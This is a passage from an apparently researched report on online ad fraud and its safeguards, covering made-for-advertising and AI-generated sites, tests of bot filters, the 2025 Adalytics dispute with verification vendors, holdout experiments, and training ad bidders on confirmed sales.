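| 2024 | 6.2% | Members' spending, now including TV | Not in the release |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.8% | The median advertiser's share | 21 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.39% | All spending, 45.6% of it on TV | 21 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.1% | All spending, 47.5% of it on TV, after other deductions | 66 |

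These figures are not directly comparable. In its 2025 release, the ANA compares a median of 0.8% with "15% only two years ago," but the 15% was an average, and the 2023 median was 10%. In its 2026 report, the ANA says the share stayed between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025, which doesn't match the 0.8%, so it has evidently calculated the share in more than one way.

Including TV in total ad spending lowers the share that goes to made-for-advertising sites, even if an advertiser keeps buying the same mix of websites. For example, moving half its web budget to TV would halve that share.

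The 2026 report also counts made-for-advertising sites last, after subtracting fees, invalid traffic, unmeasurable ads and unviewable ads, in that order, from total spending. An unviewable ad on such a site therefore counts only as unviewable. Because of this order, the better-performing half of advertisers appears to spend more on these sites than the other half (1.1% against 0.8%), although it spends less as a share of the money left after the earlier deductions (2.0% against 2.4%).

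Across all members, 44.4% of spending was left before the last step, so the 1.1% of total spending that went to made-for-advertising sites was about 2.5% of what remained. Web ads accounted for 42.3% of all spending. If web ads got through the earlier steps as often as other ads, made-for-advertising sites received about 6% of the remaining web spending. On this rough estimate, their share fell by more than half from 15%, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

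The measured share also depends on how sites are classified. The industry had no agreed definition until September 2023, when the ANA and three other trade groups listed features such as a high ratio of ads to content and heavy use of paid traffic. Auditors still rely on lists of classified sites. If advertisers block the listed sites and the money moves to similar unlisted ones, the measured share still falls.

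### Did the safeguard work?

Some of the fall probably reflects which companies joined the audits. In an ANA survey, only 8% of companies had been tracking made-for-advertising sites before the first results came out in June 2023, so the original 21 had little chance to guard against them. Companies that volunteered for regular audits after the publicity knew what the auditors would look for, and many may have cut back their spending on these sites before joining.

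The best evidence that made-for-advertising sites lost revenue from buyers beyond the ANA's members comes from a seller, Equativ. Its Curt Larson told AdExchanger that these sites received 20% to 30% of publisher revenue in 2023, but between zero and 2% when his company blocked them completely. Exchanges sell to many buyers outside the ANA, so caution among its members alone can't explain the drop. Larson was promoting his company's new policy and gave round numbers, but Kane also says that many sites declined as more buyers blocked them.

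Forrester wrote in 2024 that these sites took over 10% of open programmatic spending, well above the 6.2% among ANA members. But Forrester credits the ANA for the estimate, and its figure of over $10 billion a year matches the ANA's from 2023, which used logs that ended in January 2023. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what other advertisers were doing in 2024, including whether they lagged behind ANA members.

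Adalytics independently checked whether made-for-advertising sites were being blocked. In January 2024 it found ads on these sites from 16 of the 17 publicly named participants in the ANA study. A single ad was enough to put a brand on its list, so spending on the sites could still have fallen sharply. It also found that exchanges that had announced blocks were still selling ad space on the sites, including through private deals at Sharethrough, which had promised to remove them. No ads bought through The Trade Desk appeared on the sites, possibly because of that platform's own rules. So blocking could work, but an exchange's announcement was poor evidence that it had actually blocked the sites.

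The evidence suggests that the fall was real and reached beyond the ANA's volunteers, but it is less clear which remedy caused it. Inclusion lists, exchange blocks and bad publicity all arrived within a couple of years, and each would have reduced the sites' thin margins. According to a one-line summary on AdExchanger, brands that followed the ANA's advice cut these sites to about 1% of their budgets, but the summary includes no comparison with brands that ignored the advice.

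Money that leaves these sites does not necessarily pay for better ads. MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years* reports that the ANA's estimate of total waste grew even as the part from these sites shrank. Sellers of other ad space can exploit the same measures. PPC Land's *Gaming desktop apps take 11% of web bid requests* reports Jounce's finding that desktop gaming apps, whose ads fool viewability tools, supply 11.2% of the web ad space offered to automated buyers. Their share of spending may be much lower.

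### Machine-written sites

The ANA (2026) connects the rise in early 2026 with "AI slop," low-value pages that software mass-produces to carry ads, and calls it an emerging subtype of made-for-advertising site. But the number of advertisers supplying data also jumped from 35 to 66 that quarter, and the new members could account for some or all of the increase. If the original 35 kept their share at 0.4% and every advertiser counts equally, the 31 newcomers would need an average share of only about 1.9% to bring the total to 1.1%. They would need a higher share if the ANA weights by spending, since total spending rose by just $18 million. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), released in August, covers the following quarter but gives no share for these sites, so it doesn't show whether the rise continued.

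The first measurement of machine-written sites in the same data came in July from TAG (2026), an industry body that certifies advertising companies, working with the ANA and its data firm Fiducia. The estimate for AI slop was 1.3% of open-web spending when software evaluated individual pages and people verified what it flagged, and 2.4% when whole sites were classified. There was no earlier figure for comparison, so neither estimate can show whether slop had grown.

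TAG treats the 2.4% share for AI slop as comparable to the 1.1% for made-for-advertising sites, but the two are shares of different totals. TAG also found that 88% of AI slop counts as made-for-advertising. If the 2.4% is right, sites that are both must take at least 2.1% of open-web spending, nearly twice the benchmark's figure for all made-for-advertising sites. This also suggests that the 1.1% understates their share of open-web spending.

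The machine-written sites scored better than the clean ones:

| | AI slop | Clean sites |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewable ads | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Cost per thousand ads that passed the quality checks | $7.08 | $6.15 |

The made-for-advertising sites in the 2023 study attracted buyers with a discount, but here advertisers paid 15% more for the worse pages. PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* (2026) explains that such sites load fast, carry easily measured ads and avoid bot traffic because their income depends on passing verification. The standard checks don't test whether a person wrote the page.

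PPC Land reports that the measurement firm DoubleVerify exposed a network of more than 200 such sites whose articles cost about $2.25 each. At that price an operator can replace a blocked site quickly, although it still has to pay for visitors. Inclusion lists work better than blocklists against these replacements because a new site stays blocked until someone approves it, whatever its scores. TAG classed 3.7% of impressions on unknown sites as AI slop, but found effectively none on known publishers' sites.

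## Tests of bot filters with planted ads and known bots

The ANA's audit of made-for-advertising sites put invalid traffic at 0.78% of impressions, but that figure counts only the bots that measurement firms caught. To measure how many bots a filter misses, testers need traffic they already know is fake. Researchers have obtained this by running ads that no one would click out of interest and by tracking known crawler bots.

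### Ads nobody should want to click

*Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads* (Haddadi, 2010) proposes mixing decoys, which advertisers never pay for, in with ordinary ads. A "bluff ad" shows either irrelevant text to a suitable audience or sensible text to people chosen at random. Most people will ignore it, but a bot that clicks on whatever it finds will click on it too. The ad network compares clicks on bluff ads with clicks on real ones, and a high ratio for a site or visitor suggests a bot.

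In the paper's only test, Haddadi ran Google ads for three weeks aimed at British women interested in traveling to Asia. The ordinary travel ad got 2 clicks from 264 views, and a bluff ad about internet routing got none from 140. Haddadi says the results strongly support the idea, but the sample is too small for that. Even if people clicked on the bluff ad as readily as on the real one, it would get no clicks in about one in three such tests. Haddadi kept the ads on Google's own search pages to avoid bots, so the test measured only how people respond.

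Bogorad et al. (2019) develop the same idea in *Detecting Spam Publishers By Serving Honeypot Ads*, describing an ad that holds little appeal for people but that bots can't distinguish from a genuine one. Disguising these ads from bots has become harder. Haddadi already worried that bots might spot irrelevant ads by looking words up in a dictionary, and a bot built on a current language model could read the ads.

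### Fake clicks on ten ad networks

In *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*, Dave, Guha and Zhang (2012) developed a method for advertisers to estimate click-spam without the ad network's help. They define click-spam as paid clicks from visitors who have no interest in the advertiser's site. Because a visitor's intent can't be determined from a single click, the method estimates only the share of an ad's clicks that are spam.

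The advertiser picks some behavior that suggests real interest, such as a purchase. It sends some visitors through an extra page, where they have to wait a few seconds or click a link before going on, and where uninterested visitors are more likely to give up. It also runs a control ad with the same targeting but a text of random words, to see how many uninterested visitors get past the extra page anyway. The share of clicks with real interest behind them is then:

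P = g_d × (l − l′ × d/d′) / (n × g_i)

Here n is the number of clicks that go straight to the advertiser's page, and g_d is the number of those visitors who show the chosen behavior. From the real ad, l visitors get past the extra page, and g_i of them show the behavior. From the control ad, l′ visitors get past it. The real ad appears d times and the control ad d′ times. The part in brackets estimates how many interested visitors got past the extra page.

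Suppose the real ad sends 1,000 people straight to the page, and 60 of them show the chosen behavior. It sends another 250 past the extra page, and 30 of them show it. The control ad, shown equally often, sends 100 people past the extra page. Subtracting those 100 from the 250 leaves 150 interested visitors from the real ad, one in five of whom showed the behavior. If the same proportion holds for people who came directly, the 60 represent 300 interested visitors, and the other 700 clicks, or 70%, were click-spam.

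The researchers ran 216 ads on ten networks, including Google, Bing, Facebook and AdMob, mostly in early 2012. The ads appeared 26 million times and got about 85,000 clicks. The networks charged for about 17,000 of the clicks, or one in five.

Dave and colleagues checked their method by comparing its estimates with the share of clicks that Google and Bing charged for on their search ads, assuming that the two networks caught most fake clicks. The figures were close for ads about yoga and lawnmowers, but differed for an ad about a celebrity until the researchers removed clicks from browser toolbars that hijack people's searches. They had paid for at least 48 of those clicks. The check is reasonable but partly circular, because it uses two filters as the standard for a method meant to test filters.

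The results were worse for ads on phones, but the researchers call them inconclusive because the estimates need about 25 interested visitors to become stable and the mobile ads attracted fewer than 20. One mobile network charged for more than a third of clicks, although over 95% of its visitors stayed for less than a second. On another, people clicked on the random words about as often as on the real ad, and the network charged for most of those clicks.

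The best evidence of missed fakes came from the control ads, which drew about 30,000 clicks and cost the researchers about $1,000. They investigated 26% of the control-ad traffic from reputable networks by hand and judged all of it fraudulent. The networks had typically discounted only 6% to 20% of that traffic. The researchers also found seven schemes that major networks were not blocking.

Dave and Guha did this work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owned some of the networks they tested. The paper hides most networks' names and rescales many results, so readers can't tell which network did best. The test for interest was also easy to pass, since a visitor only had to stay five seconds and, on a computer, move the mouse once. Methbot's software simulated mouse movements, so it could have passed.

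Dave (2014) later tested the filters more directly. Her dissertation, *Measuring, fingerprinting and catching click-spam in ad networks*, identified twenty patterns that an ad network could easily detect in clicks from botnets, scripts and sites that pay people to click. When she simulated these patterns, no network caught all twenty, though this was a strict test, since a network that caught nineteen would also fail. She also found that outsiders can work out a network's rules by testing them, which weakens the case for keeping those rules secret.

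One response was to look for publishers with unusually high returns instead of examining clicks. In *ViceROI* (2013), Dave, Guha and Zhang observe that click-spam has to earn its operators a better return than honest publishing, or they would not bother. A bot can easily imitate a person's mouse movements, but its owner can't keep profits at an honest site's level without giving up the reason for the fraud. Another approach, *Clicktok* (2019), plants bait clicks to expose fraud, and its designers report a detection rate of 95%.

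### Real visitors with forged interests

Advertisers pay more to reach people whose browsing suggests an interest in their products. In *Your Online Interests*, Meng, Xing and colleagues (2014) tested whether a site could earn more by making its visitors appear to have valuable interests. In the scheme, the site secretly loads other pages in a visitor's browser. The ad exchange adds those pages to the visitor's interest profile, and advertisers who want people with those interests bid more.

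The researchers replayed a week of browsing by 619 people through automated browsers instead of doing this to real visitors. They ran clean and altered copies of each person's profile at the same time from the same internet address, so any consistent difference in the ads must have come from the alteration.

The effect was large for retargeting, in which an advertiser shows ads to people who have already visited its site. When the researchers used a single advertiser's site to alter the profiles, retargeted ads on their own test page rose from under 2% of the total to 56% on average. Ads based on broader interests changed less, with the chosen category gaining at most 12 percentage points.

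Meng and colleagues estimate that combining both methods would have raised revenue by an average of 34% across 19 popular live sites. Two sites would have more than doubled their revenue, and one would have lost slightly. Altering broad interests alone would have added only about 2%. They based these estimates on Google's published index of ad prices for different product categories, not on actual payments to the sites.

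A perfect bot filter would not stop this scheme, because in practice the visitors would be people. The site forges the evidence about who visitors are that the buyer uses to predict conversions, but it doesn't forge the conversions themselves. A bidder that learns from sales should therefore eventually lower its bids for these visitors, who rarely buy, unless someone fakes the sales as well.

In *AdBudgetKiller*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2018) used fake browsing profiles to attract a chosen advertiser's ads and use up its budget. They worked out the targeting strategies of 87% of the 291 large advertisers they studied. In tests on one advertiser of their own and three others, they report fetching 40,958 ads and using up as much as $155.89 within an hour.

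Both experiments show that automated ad buying responds to forged evidence within hours, and the comparison by Meng and colleagues is better controlled than any of the advertisers' reports on fake leads. But much of the response came from rules that advertisers had set in advance, such as targeting anyone who visits a certain page, so the experiments don't show that a bidder learned to prefer the source of the forgeries.

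### Harmless crawlers and paid filters

In March 2025 Adalytics published a study based on the records of three crawlers that visit websites for purposes such as research and security. The records span more than seven years and two million websites. One crawler, run by HTTP Archive, identifies itself as a bot, uses well-known Google data center IP addresses, and has been on the advertising industry's list of bots since 2013. Another, URLScan.io, scans pages for security threats, and Adalytics did not name the third.

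Platforms had shown the crawlers ads from thousands of brands, many of which appeared to be paying for protection from bots. In September 2022, HTTP Archive's crawler received a US Navy ad with a billing label that mentioned DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. On a Tripadvisor page, a tool from Integral Ad Science (IAS) identified URLScan's crawler as a bot, but the crawler still received an Air New Zealand ad with a label that mentioned IAS's filter.

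IAS's tool for publishers includes its classification of a visitor in the data that a web page loads, so Adalytics could check how the tool classified known bots. It labeled URLScan's crawler as human 77% of the time. It did the same for HTTP Archive's crawler, which is not disguised, 17% of the time according to the study's summary and 16% according to its detailed results. The classifications were sometimes inconsistent. During one visit by URLScan to a Swiss news page, the tool returned 57 classifications, 40 "bot" and 17 "human."

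These percentages describe a tool that IAS sells to publishers, not the version that advertisers buy, which may use other data. They also don't measure the share of ads that went to bots. Adalytics says its study does not measure how common the problem is or establish which company was at fault. When an ad reaches a bot, one firm may have correctly identified the bot and another may have ignored the warning.

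Publishers can block declared bots, and some do. Reuters and The Wall Street Journal blocked visitors that identified themselves as HTTP Archive's crawler, so those visitors saw no ads. The Arena Group, which runs several magazine sites and also blocks declared bots, told Adalytics that bots usually make up 25% to 30% of its traffic. It argued that by showing them ads it would gain short-term revenue but distort its own data and lose advertisers' trust.

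### Ads placed with an AI bidding tool

Some of the ads came from campaigns that apparently used Scibids, an AI bidding tool that DoubleVerify bought in 2023. Scibids builds a separate bidding algorithm for each advertiser from records of individual ad views and the results the advertiser wants. URLScan's crawler had received ads for Progressive, an insurer, and for the Ontario government's lottery company, and Adalytics found the name Scibids in their billing labels. The crawler received one Progressive ad on a page that had failed to load properly.

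These ads are more relevant to faked rewards than most of the study because bots came into contact with software that learns how to bid. If Scibids counted bot views as successes, it could have learned to buy more of them. But Adalytics has no record of how the tool's bids changed, and doesn't show whether the bot views stayed in the tool's data. A label on an ad also can't prove which algorithm set its price.

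Unlike bots run to earn money from ads, the crawlers had no reason to click, fill in forms or return to a site because its ads paid well. A bidder that maximizes sales might therefore lower its bids for an honest site that the crawlers visited. A bidder that maximizes viewable ads might raise its bids for the same site if the measurement firm mistook the crawlers for people.

### The vendors' replies

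DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* argues that an advertiser doesn't necessarily pay when an ad is shown to a bot. Filters can work before the bid, to avoid buying the ad, or after the ad has run, to remove it from the count of billed ads. DoubleVerify says its later check removes all the declared bots it identifies but didn't stop before the bid, and that the Media Rating Council's rules require only the later check. TAG's chief executive, Mike Zaneis, also says either stage is acceptable, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, a news report on the study.

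DoubleVerify reviewed 115 examples from the study. In 62 of them, it found no sign that its measurement was running, and another 10 were too old for its records. In the remaining 43, it says it had correctly marked every ad view as invalid after the ad ran. It also says that filtering before the bid was off or unavailable in the 27 examples from 2024, often because the ad was part of a test. In at least one case, DoubleVerify's bot avoidance appeared on the billing label although the advertiser had not switched it on.

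Its most damaging criticism concerns URLScan's crawler, which it says accounts for more than 90% of the examples. The crawler normally presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify that identifying itself as a bot "would defeat the purpose of the tool." Missing it is therefore much more excusable than missing a bot that identifies itself. AdExchanger at first wrongly reported that URLScan's crawlers identify themselves, but corrected the story the same day.

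DoubleVerify's reply has weak points too. The company says every example that mentions its code involves URLScan, but Adalytics describes several that involve HTTP Archive's declared crawler, including the Navy ad and one for Pfizer. The 43 successes come from DoubleVerify's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. An ad buyer told AdExchanger that DoubleVerify, in its defense, assumes every client pays for checks both before and after the bid. Three buyers also pointed out that advertisers owe the fee for pre-bid filtering even if the bot views are later taken off the bill.

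The two companies' percentages measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. DoubleVerify says declared bots and known data centers account for well under 1% of automated ad views, and that its filter reduces the declared bots' share to below 0.03%. Adalytics gives the share of known bots that a tool mistook for people. Suppose declared bots made up 1% of a campaign's views and a filter missed 16% of those bot views. Missed bots would account for 0.16% of all views, or $1,600 of a $1 million budget if every view cost the same. A filter can therefore have a high error rate on easy cases and still cost the advertiser little on those cases.

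IAS said it took the claims seriously but called the methods behind them flawed. A former IAS employee told AdExchanger that the company had run its detection code on only half of ad views, which might explain some of the misses. Google said advertisers probably had not paid for many of these ads, and that it sometimes lets an ad run to avoid alerting fraudsters or to collect more evidence about a visitor. The Trade Desk said it uses its own tools and its partners' tools. According to one ad buyer, its system can't skip an ad slot because of the browser a visitor declares, so a verification firm may not receive the most obvious clue in time.

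An anonymous publisher that ran its own analysis told AdExchanger that DoubleVerify's tool for publishers labeled URLScan's crawler as human 21% of the time on the publisher's sites. That is far lower than IAS's 77%, but the two samples cover different sites and possibly different dates.

All sides have a commercial interest. DoubleVerify and IAS earn fees for filtering, and Google earns money from the ads whose quality it checks. DoubleVerify accuses Adalytics of attacking verification firms to promote its own services.

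On the day the study came out, Senator Mark Warner asked the Justice Department to investigate whether verification firms had failed to deliver services that the government paid for, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to look into false advertising. His letters relied on the study's findings and were not official conclusions. DoubleVerify also pointed out in its reply that Adalytics was in litigation over an earlier report on the mislabeling of user IDs.

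### The bill, the ad slot and the learning data

Much of the argument between Adalytics and the vendors is about what a filter is supposed to protect. An advertiser may want to avoid showing ads to bots, paying for those ads, and training its bidder on data from bots. Achieving one of these goals doesn't guarantee the others.

| What needs protecting | When the filter has to act | What the 2025 dispute established |
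|---|---|---|
| The ad slot | Before the bid | Known bots received ads, in some cases after a tool had identified them |
| The bill | Before the advertiser makes its final payment | Disputed; vendors say they remove bots from the count, while Adalytics says some advertisers' records show charges |
| The learning data | Before the bidder next updates its estimates | Neither side reported a measurement |

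When rewards are faked, filtering the data the bidder learns from matters most and has the tightest deadline. A vendor that removes a month's bot records just before invoicing keeps them off the bill, but the bidder may have been using them to adjust its bids every half hour until then. Google lets some suspicious ads run, which may help catch fraudsters but also creates more records that someone has to remove later.

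Removing only part of the bot data can be worse than removing none. The earlier bidder had 200 past clicks and 4 conversions. Suppose bots supplied the 100 clicks and 10 conversions that raised its bid from 4 cents to about 9. If the platform refunds the clicks but leaves everything in the learning data, the bid stays at about 9 cents. If it deletes the clicks but keeps the conversions, the bidder has 14 conversions from 200 clicks, a rate of 7%, and bids 14 cents. The bid returns to 4 cents only if the platform deletes both. Google's reports sometimes keep a conversion after its click is removed, though the data its bidder learns from may not.

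The industry's technical standard for ad auctions, quoted by Adalytics, recommends that exchanges and bidders refuse to trade ad views from known or suspected bots, mark those views in their logs, and leave them out of counts used for "planning, forecasting, and reporting systems." A bidder's forecasts of clicks and conversions seem to fall under this advice. But the standard doesn't mention training data by name, and neither Adalytics nor DoubleVerify reports whether companies apply the advice to it.

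None of the tests described here, including the academic studies, fed fake conversions to a live bidder and then traced its spending. Dave and colleagues measured what networks charged for, and Meng and colleagues recorded which ads appeared. Such an experiment would need a comparison campaign and a record of bids, which the advertisers' reports lacked. It would also have to continue after a filter had identified the fakes, to see whether the two campaigns' bids became similar again.

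Known crawlers can't fill that gap, because nobody pays them for fooling the bidder. How often filters miss them is also an unreliable guide to how filters perform against fraudsters. Fraudsters have more reason to hide, so a filter that misses a declared crawler may do worse against a fraudster. But a fraud operation has to generate enough traffic to make money, which can leave patterns that a crawler's occasional visits don't. Vendors may also put more effort into catching operations that cost their clients millions.

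### AI agents that browse for customers

The tests with known bots assume that an automated visitor can't be a customer. An AI agent that compares car insurance and buys a policy for its user is automated, but it brings the insurer a real customer. Adalytics reports that some brands had already found AI companies' crawlers and scrapers in their ad logs. Those programs collect pages and buy nothing, but a filter that detects only an automated browser in a data center may not be able to tell them from a shopping agent.

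If the filter removes every agent, the bidder loses some genuine sales from its data and will bid too little on sites where people send agents to shop. Accepting every visitor that claims to be an agent could let in fraudsters who make the same claim. Made-for-advertising sites have human visitors, but their ads may produce few customers. Whether a visitor is human is therefore a poor measure of whether the advertiser gained anything.

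Whether to count a shopping agent's activity as genuine may depend on the event. A banner that only an agent has loaded was never shown to a person, so it makes little sense to count it as a viewable ad. An insurance policy that the agent's user has paid for and kept is a sale like any other. Requests for a quote are harder to judge, because a shopping agent and a fraudster's bot can submit the same form with the same working phone number. The insurer has to call the number to find out whether anyone there wants a policy.

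## Holdout tests, verified sales and payment terms as safeguards

An advertiser can also protect itself without judging its visitors. It can run a holdout test, an experiment that checks whether its ads brought in any customers. It can also train the bidder only on confirmed sales, or delay paying a publisher until it has had time to confirm the sales.

### Two groups of a million people

In a holdout test, an advertiser or ad platform randomly divides possible customers into two groups and shows ads to only one. Because the split is random, the groups should otherwise behave alike, so any difference in sales beyond normal variation comes from the ads. Some tests randomize whole regions instead of people.

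Suppose an app maker runs such a test with a million people in each group and spends $160,000 on ads. The group that sees the ads installs the app 12,000 times, and the usual attribution rule credits the ads with 8,000 of those installs. The other group installs it 11,400 times.

reported cost per install = $160,000 / 8,000 = $20

cost per added install = $160,000 / (12,000 − 11,400) ≈ $267

The ads added 600 installs, or 7.5 for every 100 that attribution credited to them. Random variation could account for part of the gap between the groups. The 95% confidence interval is about 300 to 900 added installs, so each added install cost roughly $180 to $530. Even $180 is about nine times the reported cost.

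Faked conversions can't pass this test if the app maker counts the outcome independently, for example by adding up customers' payments in its own bank account. A rack of phones that nobody uses can produce thousands of credited installs but no payments, so it adds nothing to either group's total. Taking credit for customers who were coming anyway also fails, because they turn up just as often in the group without ads and cancel out when one group's total is subtracted from the other's. The test works because the faker has no access to the records behind it. The same idea reappears in a theorem about "decoupled" feedback.

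Fakes can pass a holdout test if it counts an event the faker can produce. Suppose the app maker compares installs, and a phone farm has phones in both groups. The farm earns money only for installs that follow an ad, so it fakes 600 in the group with ads and none in the other. The test would show 600 added installs, all of them fake. The ads did cause them in a narrow sense, since the farm would not have faked them without the ads. Sales made with stolen cards can pass in the same way if the test ends before the cardholders get their money back.

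### Experiments at eBay and Uber

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments on eBay's search ads. The returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had estimated. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because people who type "eBay" would have gone to the site anyway. On other searches, the ads did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the spending went to frequent customers whose purchases the ads did not affect, so the average return was negative.

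A former Uber marketing analyst has described a similar result on Facebook. The cost of each new customer was swinging by 10% to 20% from week to week while spending stayed the same, and he suspected that the ads had little to do with sign-ups. Uber then ran a three-month holdout test of its ads for new US customers. The ads added almost no customers, and Uber turned them off, saving about $30 million a year. Unlike Uber's $100 million switch-off, this test had a control group, and Facebook's data scientists helped validate the results. But the analyst was speaking from memory years later. He gave no sign-up counts or margin of error, and couldn't recall whether the test had split individual people or whole regions into groups.

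He didn't blame fraud. Uber had been around for about eight years, and he thought people in its big cities who still hadn't signed up had chosen not to, often because they preferred Lyft.

A phone farm, a network that steals credit, a dull ad and a market with nobody left to persuade can all produce a difference of zero in a holdout test, so the test can't show why the ads failed. That result is enough evidence to stop spending, but an advertiser who wants to accuse a network of fraud needs logs like the ones Uber examined. An average can also hide ads that work on some customers, as it would have hidden the effect of eBay's ads on new customers.

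### Automated campaigns and people who would have bought anyway

Many ads do well in holdout tests. Haus sells such tests, and its *The Meta Report* (2025) covers 640 that its customers had run on Meta ads since the start of 2024. In tests of a brand's whole account, the ads raised its main measure, such as revenue or new customers, by 19% on average. Attribution sometimes gave the ads too little credit. Meta's figures were about 15% too low when it counted only online sales within seven days of a click.

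Some of the tests compared Advantage+, Meta's automated campaigns, with campaigns set up by hand. Meta reported a 2.4% higher return on spending for Advantage+. In the experiments, however, Advantage+ earned 12% less added revenue per dollar on average, and 58% of brands did better with manual campaigns. Advantage+ spent 18% less per day, and because the first dollars usually buy the best ad slots, the gap might have been larger with equal budgets.

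Haus suggests that the software is too good at finding people who already intend to buy. Advertising to these people produces credited sales at low cost, but many of them would have bought without the ad. If this is right, the software was gaming its specification even though no one was faking sales.

The result depended on when the test ended. Advantage+ was 9% ahead at the midpoint and fell behind only by the end, because the manual campaigns produced more late sales. An advertiser who stopped halfway might have chosen the wrong campaign. The average test ran for 18.6 days, followed by 8.8 days of observation. These brands spend an average of $14 million a year on Meta, so their results may not apply to a local roofer.

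### How many people a test needs

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzes 25 experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with an estimated return of 20% could have lost 30% of its money or made 70%.

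The cause is that individual spending varies enormously compared with the effect of an ad. In an earlier version, Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, work through a typical retail campaign. It costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales during the campaign are $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. The expected test statistic is:

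t = √(N/2) × Δ/σ

Here N is the number of people in each group, Δ the difference in average sales and σ the standard deviation. With a million people in each group, t is 3.3, which is usually enough to show that the ads had some effect. With 100,000 in each, t is 1.04, and the test would miss the effect 74% of the time.

Showing that the campaign made money is harder still. The campaign breaks even at 28 cents per person, so the retailer has to detect a difference of 7 cents, a fifth as large. Reaching the same t-statistic would take 25 times as many people, or 50 million.

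Without an experiment, the errors can be much larger. In another example from Lewis and Rao, an ad costs half a cent to show and each added sale brings $30 in profit, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference is 600 times the effect the advertiser is trying to measure.

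Platforms have made tests easier to run. According to Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025), an experiment that might once have cost more than $100,000 can now cost $5,000, and better methods produce conclusive results up to 50% more often. But at 14 cents per person, $5,000 reaches only about 36,000 people. For the typical retailer above, t would be about 0.6, far too low to show an effect. A smaller firm may do better. Lewis and Rao warn that their results don't necessarily apply to small firms or new products, and yes-or-no outcomes such as installs vary less than dollar amounts.

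During a test, the advertiser also loses any sales that the withheld ads would have produced. The former Uber analyst describes a test that keeps the budget unchanged by spending nothing on one group, the normal amount on a second and double on a third. This also shows how much the extra spending adds.

A typical holdout test takes weeks, which is too slow for the bidder's reward signal, but the advertiser can use the result to correct the target cost. If a real install is worth $40 to an app maker and the ads add 7.5 installs for every 100 credited, the app maker should pay no more than $3 for a credited install. However, this correction lowers bids on every site by the same proportion. In the earlier example of two sites, the human site would still appear to cost two and a half times as much per install as the bot-heavy one. To correct the ranking, the advertiser would have to test each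 site separately, which would leave fewer people in each test and widen the error bars.

### Training the bidder on confirmed leads and sales

An advertiser can change the ranking directly by choosing a reward signal that is rarely faked. Google attaches an identifier to each ad click, and the advertiser can store it with the form the visitor fills in. When a salesperson later confirms the lead or closes the sale, the advertiser uploads that event with the identifier so that the bidding system can match it to the original click. Bids then fall wherever the leads turn out to be fake, as in the example of the two sites.

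Google's *Best practices for generating high-quality leads* recommends bidding on qualified leads if the chosen event has happened at least 15 times across the account in the past 30 days, and ideally within seven days of the ad interaction. It also recommends uploading the results every day. Google's *Performance Max best practices for lead generation* recommends waiting one to two weeks before making major changes, or up to six weeks if conversions are scarce.

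There is little public evidence on how much this helps. In the Google announcement *42 Launches Redefining Lead Generation*, Marvin says that advertisers who connected offline and app data through a Google tool saw their incremental return on spending rise by an average of 26%. The figure comes from Google's own data for April 2025 to April 2026 and covers only search campaigns that bid on the value of conversions. She doesn't describe the comparison group, and firms that connect their sales records may be better run in other ways. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of removing fakes from that of finding better customers.

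Meta offers a different kind of correction, a setting called Incremental Attribution, which directs campaigns toward conversions that an ad is more likely to have caused. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) compares the added return from this setting with the return from Meta's standard one, using experiments to measure both:

| Period of the tests | Added return, relative to the standard setting | 80% interval |
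|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1.10 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.43 |

The later result is encouraging, but the reversal is less certain than it looks. The first interval includes 1, so the new setting may never have been worse. More of the recent tests came from brands that sell only directly to consumers. The ratio was 1.38 for those brands and 1.02 for brands that also sell through other channels. Some tests ran both settings side by side, while others compared a brand's results with its separate tests of the standard setting.

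Incremental Attribution should help most against stolen credit and wasted ads, because a good model would learn that those customers would have come anyway. It may help less against a phone farm. The farm's installs happen only when someone has paid for an ad, so a model trained on installs could greatly overestimate the ad's effect.

### Retractions and excluded dates

An advertiser can count every form immediately and withdraw the fakes later, instead of waiting for confirmation. Google gives hotel advertisers seven days to correct the data their bidder learns from. This limit may apply to other advertisers too, since Google's *How to adjust your conversions* states it without restricting it to hotels. According to the same page, advertisers can correct reports for up to 55 days. If the seven-day limit applies to all advertisers, withdrawing a fake lead that a salesperson discovers on day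 10 will remove it from the report but not from the bidder's data. Corrections can also come too early, since Google may not yet have recorded a conversion within a day of the click.

If the bidder counts all forms, a fake that nobody notices is still counted as a success. Counting only confirmed leads excludes that fake, but it also excludes genuine leads that the sales team never calls.

Excluding whole dates from the bidder's data suits a sudden burst of fakes better than a steady supply, because an advertiser who gets fake leads every day would have to exclude nearly everything. Google says the exclusion should cover at least 90% of the affected clicks, including earlier clicks whose conversions arrived during the problem. If conversions take five days to arrive and the problem lasted from October 15 to 18, the advertiser should exclude October 10 to 18. When the problem affects a week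 or more of clicks, performance may fluctuate for one or two conversion cycles.

### Rare events and frequent ones

The events that are hardest to fake are often too rare to learn from. Suppose a kitchen company gets 100 forms a month, of which 10 become qualified leads and 2 become sales. Only the forms meet Google's minimum of 15. The random error in an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so it is about 10% for forms, 32% for qualified leads and 71% for sales across the whole account. The errors are larger for the individual sites and searches the bidder has to compare, because each has fewer events.

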